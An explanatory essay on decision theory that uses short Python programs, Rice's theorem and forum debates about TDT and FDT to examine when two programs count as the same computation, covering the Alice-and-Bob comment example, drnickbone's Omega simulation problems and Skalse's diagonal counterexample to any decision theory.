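The player uses `same` to check whether the player itself is equivalent to a program that always cooperates. It then defects on every input if the result is yes and cooperates on every input if the result is no, so either result is wrong.

Henry Gordon Rice proved the general result in 1953. If a property depends only on what a program outputs, and some programs have it while others don't, then no test can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property. The proof follows the same pattern. Given one program that has the property and one that lacks it, we can write a third that runs the supposed test on itself and then imitates whichever of the two makes the test's answer false. The theorem applies to "cooperates with every opponent" but not to "contains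 a comment", which anyone can check by looking at the text.

No program can decide in every case whether two players are equivalent, even if both are certain to finish. For any program *M*, one can write a player that receives a number *n*, runs *M* for *n* steps, and defects if *M* has finished by then and cooperates otherwise. This player always finishes, and it is equivalent to the unconditional cooperator exactly when *M* runs forever. A test for equivalence would therefore also reveal which programs run forever, and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can do that in every case.

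If two programs are certain to finish and only one input matters, running them both is an easy way to find out whether they agree. But this is not much use to a TDT agent, because the agent would learn what the other program does without learning whether that move is linked to its own.

Rice's theorem rules out only a test that always gives an answer and is always right. A test that may say "don't know" can still handle a great many pairs. Finding and deleting comments takes a single pass through the text. In Python, one line compares two programs, `a` and `b`, in a form that no longer contains any comments:

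```python
ast.dump(ast.parse(a)) == ast.dump(ast.parse(b))
```

A program can allow for renamed variables with only some extra bookkeeping. For harder pairs of programs, it can search all possible proofs in order of length. It will eventually find a proof of equivalence if one exists, but otherwise it may search forever.

An agent can lose more by missing a match than by wrongly assuming one. If two agents would act alike but neither can prove it, they may both defect and get 1 each instead of 5. An agent that wrongly assumes a match may cooperate with a defector and get 0 instead of 1. A commenter on *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics* (2026) argues that FDT still lacks an account of when two algorithms are similar enough, and that without one, an FDT agent would reliably cooperate only with agents whose source code is identical to its own. This seems too pessimistic for programs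 that differ only in their variable names, since proving that they match is trivial. The worry is more reasonable for two agents that different people wrote independently.

### Two calculators with different notation

All of this assumes that each program computes something definite. The philosopher Will MacAskill denies this for physical machines in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019). He is criticising FDT, but TDT depends just as much on whether two machines are running the same computation.

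MacAskill compares an ordinary calculator with a foreign one that shows a minus sign exactly when the ordinary one would not. If the sign means the same in both places, the foreign calculator works out the answer and then displays its negative, so the two run different algorithms. If foreigners use the sign to mark positive numbers, the two run the same algorithm and differ only in notation. MacAskill thinks nothing about the machines themselves makes one description correct. He says the same about a predictor that simulates an agent. Under one interpretation of its outputs, the simulation runs the agent's algorithm and FDT recommends taking one box, while under another it doesn't and FDT recommends taking both.

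One reader replied that the calculators are clearly isomorphic, meaning that consistent relabelling turns either one into the other. If a simulation answers in French, the agent should compare the case where it says "one box" and the simulation says "une boîte" with the case where they say "two boxes" and "deux boîtes".

This is a good answer for the calculators. Anyone who sees 669,186 on the ordinary display knows that the foreign one will show −669,186 for the same multiplication, whatever foreigners mean by the minus sign. The displays are linked under either description, and the shared node was meant to represent that link.

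In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the counterpart of the foreign calculator is a program that works out what the agent will do and returns the opposite. The rules of the game define which output counts as cooperating, so nobody can reinterpret the program's moves at will. If the agent sets its node to "cooperate", the other program defects and the agent gets 0. If it sets the node to "defect", the other program cooperates and the agent gets 6. The agent should therefore defect, and it can work this out without deciding whether the two algorithms are "the same".

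MacAskill also makes a harder objection. Most accounts of physical computation rely on a mapping from physical states to computational ones. Many such mappings exist, so a single physical process may count as running very many algorithms at once. Suppose part of the US economy happened to match the agent's algorithm under one of these mappings. When the agent imagined a different output, it would also have to imagine a different economy, even though the economy is clearly irrelevant to its choice. Allowing relabeled outputs makes this problem worse because it creates even more matches.

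Abram Demski, who had commented on a draft of the essay, agreed that this was one of the main obstacles to a satisfying account. But he thought other questions also require facts about which computations are running. For example, he expects whether an organism is suffering to depend on the computations in it. This is a fair reply to people who explain minds in terms of computation, because they need to solve the same problem, but it gives nobody else a reason to think the problem has a solution.

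The dispute resumed in the summer of 2026, when the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog repeated the calculator objection in *Functional Decision Theory* and added a puzzle. Suppose another player was psychologically identical to you until the game began, and this player defects. You should apparently defect too. But then you have acted alike, which suggests that you run the same algorithm and should cooperate. If you cooperate, you have acted differently, which suggests that you run different algorithms and should defect.

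The puzzle arises only if your choice helps determine whether you and the other player run the same algorithm. That may be a difficulty for human twins, since nobody can write down their algorithms in advance. For two deterministic programs, the texts and inputs determine whether they run the same algorithm before either one moves. If the texts and inputs are identical and one program defects, the other defects too.

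*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* (2026) responds by defining when two functions are equivalent, and gives up on defining when two algorithms are the same. It considers functions *f* and *g* equivalent if there is a relabelling φ of inputs and outputs such that φ(*f*(*x*)) = *g*(φ(*x*)). For the calculators, φ leaves the inputs unchanged and adds or removes the minus sign in the output. The relabelling may group several inputs under one label, so that every way of typing "2 + 2" counts as the same input. It may also leave some inputs out, such as those that use a key only one calculator has.

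Under the proposal, an agent should act on such a match only if it can find the match, check it and gain from it. Otherwise it follows CDT. These conditions exclude the US economy, because nobody has found a match between it and an agent's decisions that the agent could use. They also exclude a predictor that merely looks for a gene associated with taking both boxes, because the agent has no reason to think the gene would change with its decision.

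These further conditions largely determine which programs match, because with one input and two possible moves, some relabelling will match any program to any other. If one cooperates and the other defects, swapping the labels is enough. Under the proposal, two agents can also face the same problem and rightly choose differently because one is better at finding matches. By its own account, the proposal relies on human judgement to recognise some of the matches. Still, it fits the case of two programs well, because a programming language specifies what a text does, the game specifies what each output means, and a proof that two outputs agree is a particularly reliable way to check a match.

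### A comment that the program can read

Python ignores comments, but a program that receives source code as input does not have to:

```python
# written on a Tuesday
def play(my_source, their_source):
    if my_source.startswith("# written on a Tuesday"):
        return "C"
    return "D"
```

Changing "Tuesday" to "Wednesday" in the first line only makes the program defect. Both versions give the machine the same instructions, but the comment is part of the text that the program receives as `my_source`, so the edit changes the program's input.

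The two versions therefore run the same algorithm on different inputs, so they are different computations. Any test that deleted comments before comparing them would count them as the same program, yet one cooperates and the other defects. Ignoring comments is safe only if the programs also ignore them. This is easy to check in a four-line program, but Rice's theorem implies that no general test can determine whether a program's output depends on the comments in the text it reads.

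A program that reconstructs its own text by quining must keep a copy of its comments in its stored template, which is ordinary data that the machine does not skip. Two such programs with different comments therefore have different templates too. They may still provably give the same outputs, for example if neither uses that part of the template.

A comment can matter even if the program that contains it never reads it, because the opponent may, as a clique program does.

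Yudkowsky makes a similar point about the room in which Andy chooses his boxes. A predictor could simulate Andy in a room with blue walls when the real room has green ones, and the colour should not affect a sensible decision. But if Andy knows that only the real room is green, seeing the colour could greatly change how he reasons. A name in a comment might likewise be irrelevant, or a program might use it to work out which of two players it is. The simplest version of this problem comes from the forum discussion, which describes Alice and Bob, two TDT agents that are identical except for a comment stating each one's name.

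## Alice and Bob: two programs that differ only in a comment

In the forum post *Problematic Problems for TDT*, Omega simulates an agent running TDT and fills the boxes of Newcomb's problem based on what the simulation does. Some readers wondered whether a trivially altered TDT agent could tell itself apart from the simulation and safely take both boxes. The discussion soon turned to what the same trick would do in the Prisoner's Dilemma, with Alice and Bob as the two players.

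### The worry about cliques

According to the post, the trick could backfire. If two variants of TDT can each prove that their decisions are not linked, neither has a reason to cooperate, so both defect and get 1 instead of 5. TDT agents would then behave like clique programs.

A very small difference might be enough to stop two programs from cooperating. Suppose two programs are identical except for a comment, which reads "Alice" in one and "Bob" in the other. Each program receives both texts as input, its own first, so the two have different inputs and run different computations. If ten such programs with ten different names each played the other nine once, they would earn 9 points apiece instead of the 45 they would earn by cooperating. Comments containing a date or a version number would have the same effect, so a programmer could end the cooperation between two copies by correcting a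 typo in one of them.

One commenter objected that TDT is supposed to search for parts of the world that are logically equivalent to it, not for exact copies of itself. This fairly describes the aim, but a program also needs a procedure for achieving it. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Computer Scientists*, an overview of TDT and its relatives, treats cooperating with an exact copy as the minimum for a program that can read its opponent's code.

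### How Alice and Bob cooperate

Another commenter thought TDT could avoid the problem. In the example, Alice and Bob are TDT programs that are identical except for a comment stating each one's name, and each can read both programs' source code. Alice summarises Bob as "identical to me except for a different comment", and Bob summarises Alice in the same way. Both programs then apply the same algorithm to the same input, so they must produce the same result, and they cooperate.

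Here is a short version of Alice. `same_code` is a ready-made function that compares two texts after deleting their comments.

```python
# Alice
def summarise(mine, theirs):
    if theirs == mine:
        return "identical to me"
    if same_code(mine, theirs):
        return "identical to me except for a comment"
    return "a different program"
```

def decide(summary):
    if summary == "a different program":
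        return "D"
    score = {"C": 5, "D": 1}
    return max(score, key=score.get)

def play(mine, theirs):
    return decide(summarise(mine, theirs))
```

Bob's text is the same except that its first line is `# Bob`. The last line of `decide` returns the move with the higher score. The code simplifies TDT by defecting against every "different program". A full TDT agent would also look for less obvious links between the two programs.

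| Step | Alice's run | Bob's run |
|---|---|---|
| `mine` begins with | `# Alice` | `# Bob` |
| `theirs` begins with | `# Bob` | `# Alice` |
| Are the two texts equal? | No | No |
| Are they equal without comments? | Yes | Yes |
| Summary | "identical to me except for a comment" | "identical to me except for a comment" |
| Scores in `decide` | C: 5, D: 1 | C: 5, D: 1 |
| Move | C | C |

The two programs differ in the first two rows and agree in all the others. Until `summarise` finishes, they are running different computations, because they have the two texts in opposite orders. After that, both run `decide` on the same string. This is one computation running in two places, like the multiplication on the two calculators, and the shared logical node belongs there.

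Alice can prove that the two programs return the same output without knowing what that output is, which is the kind of proof TDT needs. `summarise` only checks whether two texts are equal, with or without their comments, so it returns the same summary whichever text comes first. `decide` therefore receives the same summary for both players and returns the same output.

A sceptic in the discussion thought that Bob faced a dilemma. If Bob used Alice's actions to judge whether she was the same as him, he could not treat her as the same in one problem and different in another. If he used her source code, he would have to defect, since their texts differ. The commenter who had proposed the example replied that Bob does use the source code, but can sort agents into more than two categories, including those with his algorithm and implementation and those with his algorithm but a different implementation.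 Bob expects agents in both of these categories to decide as he does when they face the same problem. This answers the sceptic, provided that Alice and Bob do face the same problem.

### Replacing names with "mine" and "the other's"

Alice's and Bob's problems differ when described by name. Alice's is "Alice must choose a move against Bob", and Bob's is "Bob must choose a move against Alice". An agent that stores its situation this way has a different input from its opponent's and no obvious reason to think that their choices match. The summary removes the difference by replacing each name with a role. Alice's name becomes "mine" when Alice is reading and "the other's" when Bob is. Both problems become "I must choose a move against a program that is identical to me except for its comment", and the rest of the argument depends on this replacement.

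The 2010 paper makes the same replacement in the chewing-gum case, which has no opponent. Mary asks whether Mary should chew gum and Norman asks whether Norman should, but they ask the same question once each replaces the name with "I". Yudkowsky supposes that people with the gene for throat abscesses, including Mary and Norman, decide by a different procedure from everyone else. He draws one logical node for all the people with the gene, as he did for the calculators, although they are not exact copies and their reasoning starts from different inputs.

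The replacement matters much less in the chewing-gum case than in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Gum lowers Mary's risk of dying whatever Norman does, so she should chew it even if she regards his decision as unrelated to hers. Alice, however, defects if she regards Bob's decision as unrelated to hers. Yudkowsky says only that Mary and Norman run the same computation "in a sense". That vagueness doesn't change what Mary should do, but for Alice and Bob it matters whether that sense is strong enough to support a proof.

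The replacement has to cover the players' goals as well as their names. Mary cares about Mary's health and Norman about Norman's, so their goals match only if both can be stated as "my health". Similarly, Alice wants points for Alice and Bob wants points for Bob. If a careless programmer wrote "maximise Alice's points" into both programs, their goals would be literally identical, but the players would no longer be in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Both would want Alice to defect and Bob to cooperate, because that gives Alice 6 points. Participants in a related forum discussion similarly argued that TDT agents with different goals can rely on symmetry only if the game stays the same when they swap both positions and goals.

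### Four versions of the program

Changing how the program treats the names makes the effect of the replacement easier to see. In each version below, Alice and Bob again differ only in their comments. The function `name` returns the name in a program's first comment.

**A program that never looks at the comment** compares the code and passes on nothing else:

```python
def play(mine, theirs):
    if same_code(mine, theirs):
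        return decide("identical to me")
    return decide("a different program")
```

Alice and Bob cooperate. Each treats the other as an exact copy, which is wrong about the text but right about the move.

The program traced above summarises by role. Alice and Bob cooperate here too, but each also detects that the other is not an exact copy. This makes no difference in this game, but the commenter introduced it because it could change what Bob does in Newcomb's problem.

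**A program that keeps the literal names** describes both players' problems and treats the decisions as linked only if the descriptions match:

```python
def play(mine, theirs):
    my_problem = name(mine) + " plays " + name(theirs)
    their_problem = name(theirs) + " plays " + name(mine)
    if same_code(mine, theirs) and my_problem == their_problem:
        return decide("identical to me")
    return decide("a different program")
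```

Alice compares "Alice plays Bob" with "Bob plays Alice", finds that they differ, and defects. Bob makes the same comparison in the opposite order and also defects, which is the outcome the post's author was worried about. Comparing two descriptions gives the same result in either order, so an outside observer can prove that Alice and Bob always make the same move. The program does not detect this link between their decisions, and each player loses 4 points as a result.

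**A program that uses alphabetical order** defects if its own name comes first:

```python
def play(mine, theirs):
    if name(mine) < name(theirs):
        return "D"
    return "C"
```

Alice defects and Bob cooperates, so Alice gets 6 and Bob gets 0, even though `same_code` would confirm that their code is the same. So to prove that their moves match, Alice also has to check how the shared code uses the comments. This is easy in the original program, because the comments affect only a test for equality.

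| How the program treats names | Alice against Bob | Alice against an exact copy |
|---|---|---|
| Never looks at them | C, C | C, C |
| Replaces them with roles | C, C | C, C |
| Keeps them literally | D, D | C, C |
| Uses alphabetical order | D, C | C, C |

All four versions cooperate with an exact copy. When Alice plays another Alice, "Alice plays Alice" matches "Alice plays Alice", and neither name comes first alphabetically. A programmer who tested the programs only against exact copies couldn't tell which of them can cooperate with an otherwise identical program that has a different name.

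Mixing the versions usually prevents mutual cooperation. If Alice never looks at comments and Bob summarises by role, their code differs and both defect, although each would have cooperated with a player of the same version. If Alice summarises by role and Bob uses alphabetical order, Bob cooperates because his name comes second, and Alice defects because his code differs from hers. Comparing texts is too crude for pairs like these. Barasz and colleagues used a different method to build agents that cooperate without having the same source code.

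### What the other program can see

The short program assumes that both players receive both texts. Suppose instead that the organiser gives Alice both texts but gives Bob only his own, leaving his second input empty. Alice still finds that Bob is identical to her except for a comment, and she cooperates. Bob compares his code with an empty text, concludes that the programs differ, and defects. Alice gets 0, even though everything in her summary is true.

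Her mistake was to summarise Bob's code and ignore his situation. We can expect two players with the same algorithm to choose alike only if they also face the same problem, which includes what each knows about the other. Arbital gives a similar reason why two agents of this family might defect against each other. The first may be sure what kind of agent the second is, but doubt that the second is equally sure about the first.

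In the original example, the commenter described what each player sees as a chain. Bob is looking at Alice, who is looking at Bob, and so on. Alice's chain has the same form but starts with her. If roles replace the names, both chains read "I am looking at the other, who is looking at me, who is looking at the other", and they match at every step. The programs only need to know that each has received both texts and that both know this, so they don't have to follow the chain forever.

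A safer version of Alice would therefore take a third input that lists what each player has received, and state this by role in the summary: "the other is identical to me except for a comment, and we have both received both texts". If Bob has received only his own text, the summary becomes "I have received both texts and the other has received only its own". Alice can then detect that Bob's input to `decide` will differ from hers and that the proof of matching moves no longer applies.

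### A requirement that the theory does not state

The commenter who proposed Alice and Bob wrote only that their algorithm would "hopefully" compress the information in this way. The caution was justified, because TDT's decision rule does not require a programmer to write `summarise`. Under the rule, an agent chooses the best output for the computation it is running, supposing that the same output occurs wherever that computation runs. In Alice's case, that computation could naturally be read as either `play` with both texts as input, which runs only in Alice, or `decide` with the summary as input, which also runs in Bob.

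On the second reading, cooperation follows immediately. On the first, Alice needs a further proof that her output and Bob's agree before she can merge the two nodes under Yudkowsky's rule for equivalent statements. That proof is short for the program above only because its author wrote it to treat the names symmetrically. No such proof exists for the program that uses alphabetical order. Yudkowsky says that the differences between Mary's and Norman's reasoning do not affect the output "on the appropriate level of abstraction", but he gives no procedure for finding that level.

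Yudkowsky's discussion of wall colours has the same gap. He imagines Andy in a red room, aware that the colour matters somehow. Andy takes the colour into account and concludes that, since the room is red, he will take only the opaque box. In a blue room, he concludes the same thing from the room being blue, so the colour enters his reasoning without changing his choice. Alice might similarly reason that, since her name is Alice, she will cooperate, and Bob that, since his name is Bob, he will. But Yudkowsky says we should expect Andy to reason like this; he doesn't say we can prove it. A program that decides by alphabetical order also takes its name into account, but its name determines what it does.

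The comment determines the outcome if the programmer uses alphabetical order, but has no effect if the programmer replaces names with roles. Neither program relies on a factual error about the comment, so an agent can't decide whether the comment should matter by examining it more carefully.

The participants disagreed about what TDT requires here. The sceptic thought that ignoring differences in comments was the whole point of the theory, so Alice and Bob were one agent and didn't need separate names. The other commenter found nothing in the standard descriptions of TDT that implied this. To avoid arguing about the word, the commenter suggested calling the agent that ignores comments TDT1 and the agent that notices them TDT2. Both designs cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma between Alice and Bob. Two careful readers attributed different designs to the same theory, which is good evidence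 that its published statement leaves the choice open.

Participants in the related forum discussion reached a similar conclusion. One thought that two agents with isomorphic TDT algorithms (ones with the same structure) should cooperate even if their goals differ. Another replied that the difficulty is defining "isomorphic" and explaining how the agents would find out that they are, and doubted that TDT was specified well enough to guarantee cooperation between agents that are not exactly symmetric.

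According to Arbital, it is unclear whether TDT's causal diagrams can usefully represent any link more complicated than the same algorithm running in two places. The summary avoids this difficulty by reducing the case of Alice and Bob to a single algorithm running in two places.

In *A problem with Timeless Decision Theory (TDT)*, Drescher asked why an agent that already had a module for detecting links between computations would not use that module directly to solve its decision problems. In Alice's program, `summarise` is a small module of this kind. Drescher is right that detecting the link is the harder part, since `decide` only has to compare 5 with 1. But Alice still needs `decide` to choose a move, because `summarise` can only establish that Bob will make the same move as she does.

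### Matching moves can both be defections

The proof that Alice and Bob make the same move assumes nothing about `decide` except that it is deterministic. The proof would still hold if `decide` always returned "D". Alice and Bob would then read each other's code, summarise it correctly, and both defect, getting 1 each.

The proof requires `decide` to be deterministic. If `decide` could toss a private coin and cooperate with probability *p*, the shared summary would guarantee that both players used the same *p*, but not that they made the same move. Each player's expected payoff would be 5*p*² + 6*p*(1 − *p*) + (1 − *p*)², or 1 + 4*p*. This is highest when *p* is 1, so a coin toss does not help with these payoffs. If the payoff for exploiting a cooperator were 12 instead of 6, the expected payoff would be 1 + 10*p* − 6*p*². The best value of *p* would then be 5/6, which would give each player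 about 5.17 on average, compared with 5 if both always cooperated.

Even without any randomness, a causal decision theorist could accept every row of the trace and still write a program that defects. The line that sets the scores would differ by holding Bob's move fixed, so defecting would always score 1 higher than cooperating. Causal versions of Alice and Bob would therefore both defect, even if they had proved that their moves would match.

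## The same comment in Newcomb's problem

Alice and Bob gain nothing in the Prisoner's Dilemma by noticing that their comments differ. The commenter who invented them was mainly interested in a version of Newcomb's problem in which noticing the comment is worth money. That version comes from *Problematic Problems for TDT*, in which the pseudonymous drnickbone looked for fair problems where TDT does worse than CDT.

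### Omega simulates a TDT agent

Omega, who always tells the truth, shows an agent two boxes. Box A contains $1,000. Omega says that before the agent arrived, it simulated an agent running TDT in this same problem. Omega put $1,000,000 in box B if the simulated agent took only box B, and left box B empty if the simulated agent took both boxes. Omega does not reveal what the simulated agent chose.

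An agent running TDT treats its own choice and the simulated one as the output of a single computation. It gets $1,000,000 if that output is "box B" and $1,000 if it is "both", so it takes only box B. An agent that follows CDT or EDT can work out that the simulated TDT agent chose only box B, conclude that box B is full, and take both boxes for $1,001,000. The gap grows with the amount in box A. If box A contained $900,000, the TDT agent would still take only box B, and the others would get $1,900,000.

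Some readers doubted that the description was coherent. The simulated agent has to hear the same announcement, including the part about an earlier simulation, which seems to require a simulation before that one, and so on forever. Omega can avoid this by telling every agent that it may itself be the simulation. Omega can also stop the simulation as soon as the agent chooses, so it never has to decide what the simulated boxes contain. The whole problem then fits into a short program:

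```python
def problem_1(agent):
    text = my_own_text()
    box_b = 1_000_000 if tdt(text) == "B" else 0
    if agent(text) == "B":
        return box_b
    return box_b + 1_000
```

Both `tdt` and `agent` take the text of the problem as input and return a choice. If `agent` is `tdt`, the two calls are the same computation. For any other agent, the contents of box B are already fixed when `agent` runs.

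drnickbone asked whether a TDT agent that expected this problem would want to rewrite itself to follow CDT. One commenter answered that it would not, because the simulated agent would do the same and take both boxes. Box B would then be empty, and the real agent would get $1,000.

### Ten boxes

In drnickbone's second problem, the agent must take exactly one of ten numbered boxes, one of which contains $1,000,000. Omega has simulated a TDT agent in this problem many times and put the money in the box that the simulated agent was least likely to take. If several boxes tied, Omega used the lowest-numbered one.

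A TDT agent wins only if it takes the box that it is least likely to take. The lowest of ten probabilities that add up to 1 can't be more than 1/10, so the agent does best by choosing each box with equal probability. All ten boxes then tie, Omega puts the money in box 1, and the agent wins one time in ten. Any other agent can work this out, take box 1 and win every time. With a thousand boxes, the TDT agent would win one time in a thousand.

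Choosing at random is normally a good defence against a predictor, which is why people choose random combinations for their safes. It fails here because Omega breaks ties by a fixed rule that everyone knows. That rule applies only to exact ties. If the simulated agent took box 7 very slightly less often than the others, the money would be in box 7, and a rival who overlooked this would get nothing. drnickbone suggested that Omega could treat the probabilities as equal if, say, a billion simulations showed no significant difference between them.

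### Bob takes both boxes

One commenter imagined an agent called TDT-prime, identical to TDT except for an irrelevant difference that stops Omega from recognising it as a duplicate. The commenter thought TDT-prime would take both boxes in the two-box problem and win. But Omega just runs its simulation and fills the boxes, without trying to recognise anybody. The outcome depends on whether TDT-prime itself can establish that its decision is separate from the simulated one.

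A comment in the source code can be enough. Suppose Omega announces that it simulated Alice and shows the agent her source code. Each agent also knows its own text. The following program stores the choices that TDT would reach:

```python
def choose(mine, simulated):
    if mine == simulated:
        return "B"
    return "both"
```

Omega gave the simulation Alice's text twice, once as its own and once as the simulated agent's. The real Alice receives the same two texts, so her choice and the simulated one come from the same computation, and she has to take only box B. Bob receives his own text and Alice's. Since they differ, he knows he is not the simulation. He can also work out that Alice takes only box B when she is shown her own text, so he knows box B is full and takes both boxes for $1,001,000.

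The comment is worth much more in the problem with ten boxes. drnickbone's follow-up post, *Sneaky Strategies for TDT* (2012), explains that an agent that finds its own code in the simulation should choose at random, while one that finds any difference should take box 1. Alice therefore wins one time in ten and Bob wins every time, a difference of $900,000 on average. If Omega had simulated Bob instead, Alice would have the advantage.

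Bob and Alice run the same algorithm on different inputs. A TDT agent sets the output of only one computation, in this case the algorithm run on his own input, so Bob can work out what the simulated Alice does and then hold it fixed. If he thought he was choosing what the algorithm does on every input, then when he considered taking both boxes, he would have to suppose that the simulated Alice took both too, and he would expect only $1,000.

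drnickbone calls the general rule a "sneaky strategy": take both boxes if you can prove that you are not the simulation, and otherwise take one. The proof doesn't have to come from a comment. In the follow-up post, an agent's full source code includes its state when it enters the room, with all its beliefs, preferences and proven theorems, and any difference there would do. One commenter suggested that an agent could also check the positions of the stars or the rate at which cosmic rays cause computer errors. This seems less promising, since Omega could simulate those too, and the usual story takes place in a sealed room. Even the comparison of texts fails if Omega hides which of many variants it simulated.

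### Why Bob treats Alice differently in the two games

The sceptic from the previous discussion thought Bob was inconsistent, because he treated Alice's decision as linked to his own in the Prisoner's Dilemma but as separate in Newcomb's problem. In the sceptic's view, a program can't change its answer just because doing so would be profitable.

The commenter defending Bob invited this objection by writing that Bob treats the two decisions as linked when it is to his advantage. If the payoffs determined whether the decisions were linked, the sceptic would be right, because Bob would be choosing his beliefs for the money they brought him.

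But the defender's main answer was that Bob should expect Alice to choose as he does only if they face the same problem. To check whether they do, the defender followed who is looking at whose code:

| Game | Player | With names | With roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | Simulated Alice | Alice looks at Alice, who looks at Alice | I look at myself, who looks at myself |
| Newcomb's problem | Bob | Bob looks at Alice, who looks at Alice | I look at the other, who looks at itself |
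| Prisoner's Dilemma | Alice | Alice looks at Bob, who looks at Alice | I look at the other, who looks at me |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Bob | Bob looks at Alice, who looks at Bob | I look at the other, who looks at me |

Replacing names with roles makes the descriptions of Alice's and Bob's situations match in the Prisoner's Dilemma but not in Newcomb's problem, where the simulated Alice is looking at her own code and Bob is looking at someone else's. In both games, Bob believes that Alice has his algorithm and a different comment. Only the comparison of their situations differs, and it does not involve the payoffs. The sceptic eventually accepted this, saying that Alice faces an endless chain of herself while Bob faces an endless chain of someone else.

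Another commenter explained the difference by who affects whose payoff. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Alice and Bob affect each other's payoffs, but in Newcomb's problem the simulated Alice affects Bob's payoff and he doesn't affect hers. This is true, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the real Alice doesn't affect the simulated Alice's payoff either, and the real Alice still has to take one box.

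Even two programs with identical code can decide differently if they face different problems. Suppose Omega simulated Alice, using an exact copy of her code, in the ordinary version of Newcomb's problem, and filled the real Alice's boxes according to what the simulated Alice chose. The real Alice hears a different announcement than the simulated Alice did, so she knows that she is not the simulation and can take both boxes.

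### What noticing the comment is worth

TDT1 and TDT2, which make the same moves in the Prisoner's Dilemma between Alice and Bob, come apart when Omega simulates Alice in the two-box problem:

| Design | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| TDT1 ignores the comment | Takes box B: $1,000,000 | Takes box B: $1,000,000 |
| TDT2 uses the comment | Takes box B: $1,000,000 | Takes both boxes: $1,001,000 |

Omega simulates a TDT1 version of Alice in the first row and a TDT2 version in the second. The defender concluded that TDT1 has a serious deficiency, because switching to TDT2 makes Bob richer without making anyone poorer. If Omega tossed a fair coin to decide whether to simulate Alice or Bob, and announced the result, each TDT2 agent would average $1,000,500 and each TDT1 agent $1,000,000.

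This is a good argument for TDT2 in these two games, but it does not resolve drnickbone's worry that such agents would cooperate only with exact copies. A possible answer in the follow-up post is that the agents remain linked because they all follow the same strategy and act differently only when their circumstances differ. drnickbone found this "slightly more convincing" but still wanted a formal analysis. The program that summarises by role is a small example of such a strategy, but it proves nothing about games with other structures.

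Using the comment doesn't help Alice. If Omega simulates exactly the agent that is choosing, that agent will find no difference between its own code and the simulated code, whichever design it uses. Each version of TDT therefore has a problem on which it does worse than its rivals.

### Whether the problem is fair

It is easy to invent a problem in which a given theory loses, but a problem that rewards or punishes agents for the theory they run doesn't measure how well they choose. drnickbone gives an example called Discrimination, in which Omega leaves box B empty if it detects that the agent is running TDT, and otherwise fills it. A commenter imagined Alphabetic Decision Theory, which takes whichever option comes first in alphabetical order. Omega could make it the most successful theory by paying its followers $1,000 and torturing everyone else for a year.

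Newcomb's problem looks different because any two agents that take the same boxes leave with the same amount, however they reached their decisions. It therefore seems to pass Yudkowsky's test, which requires the outcome to depend only on the decision an agent makes or is going to make.

In Newcomb's problem, a causal decision theorist can complain that one-boxers were offered a full box and two-boxers an empty one. In this problem, everyone finds the same full box, and only the TDT agent leaves $1,000 behind. TDT's defenders may want to say that Omega is rewarding irrationality, but drnickbone points out that CDT's defenders say the same about Newcomb's problem.

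Several commenters replied that the agents do not really face the same problem, because every agent except the TDT agent knows that it is not the simulation. The TDT agent lacks this information because it is a TDT agent, whatever it decides. This seems to be the best available distinction between drnickbone's problem and Newcomb's problem. When Omega predicts people in Newcomb's problem by simulating them, it simulates whoever is choosing, so nobody can rule out being the simulation. In drnickbone's problem, Omega simulates a TDT agent even if a CDT agent is choosing.

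Turning this into a definition of fairness is harder. One proposal excluded problems that simulate a particular decision theory. But Omega might run an equivalent computation that doesn't mention TDT, and Rice's theorem rules out any test that recognises every such computation. Another commenter suggested that a problem is fair if an agent that tossed a predictable coin would get the same reward as one that made the same choice by reasoning. The commenter soon withdrew this, because it would exclude games like the Prisoner's Dilemma, where another player may respond to how the agent reasons.

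Others tried to show that TDT does not lose. If Omega also pays the simulated agent, and the real agent cares about that money, TDT earns $2,000,000 in total and CDT earns $1,001,000. These assumptions change the problem instead of answering it, since Omega can end the simulation before paying the simulated agent.

A TDT agent could also take both boxes to make sure that no other agent beats it. The simulated agent would do the same, so box B would be empty and CDT agents would also get only $1,000. drnickbone considers this "TDT uber alles" strategy because a theory that never loses to its rivals might come to dominate the population of agents, but finds it baffling and rather unfriendly. Taking both boxes costs the agent $999,000. If spreading TDT were worth that much to the agent, the dollar amounts would not represent everything it cared about, and it would be facing a different problem.

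### Every theory has a problem of its own

The ten-box problem can be adapted to any decision theory, not just TDT. Commenters noticed that Omega could take any theory, which they called XDT, simulate an agent that follows it, and put the money in the box that agent was least likely to take. Agents that follow XDT would win at most one time in ten, while anyone else with enough computing power could work out where the money was.

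*A General Counterexample to Any Decision Theory and Some Responses* (Skalse, 2021) gives a simpler version with two boxes, of which the agent may take only one. The transparent box contains $1,000. The opaque box is empty if XDT permits taking it and contains $2,000 if XDT forbids it. The agent knows all this.

| What XDT recommends | Opaque box contains | XDT's follower gets | An agent that does the opposite gets |
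|---|---|---|---|
| The transparent box | $2,000 | $1,000 | $2,000 |
| The opaque box | $0 | $0 | $1,000 |

If XDT permits either choice, the opaque box is empty. An agent that always takes the transparent box then gets $1,000, the most XDT's followers can get. In every case, some other theory does at least as well as XDT and sometimes better. This is a diagonal argument, which uses a procedure's answer to construct a case where that answer is wrong. The program `contrary` defeated any supposed test for equivalent programs in the same way.

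As Skalse notes, the usual complaints about Newcomb's problem do not apply here. The organiser only needs to work out what XDT recommends, which must be possible if anyone is to follow XDT, and does not have to predict the agent. Every agent finds the same boxes with the same contents. XDT's followers could even get more money by disobeying it.

Adding an exception to the theory, such as "follow XDT, except in the problem designed to defeat it", does not help, because someone can build a new problem around the revised theory. Commenters compared this to Gödel's theorem, since adding an unprovable truth to the axioms of arithmetic gives a new system with an unprovable truth of its own.

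These problems are built around a fixed theory, not around whoever is choosing, and the difference matters. Suppose Omega instead simulates the agent itself and puts $100 in whichever of two boxes the simulated agent does not take. A deterministic agent gets nothing, and one that chooses at random wins half the time. Every agent faces the same difficulty, so the problem doesn't show that any theory is worse than another.

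One could resist the diagonal argument by denying that XDT's followers and their rivals face the same problem. Skalse distinguishes three senses of "the same". Two situations are physically equivalent if the same actions are available and have the same consequences, with the same value to the agent. They are experientially equivalent if the agents observe the same things before choosing. They are epistemically equivalent if the agents give every proposition the same probability. An XDT follower and a rival who both know which theory they follow have different expectations about what they will do, and so about how their actions correlate with the contents of the box. Their situations are therefore physically and experientially equivalent, but not epistemically equivalent.

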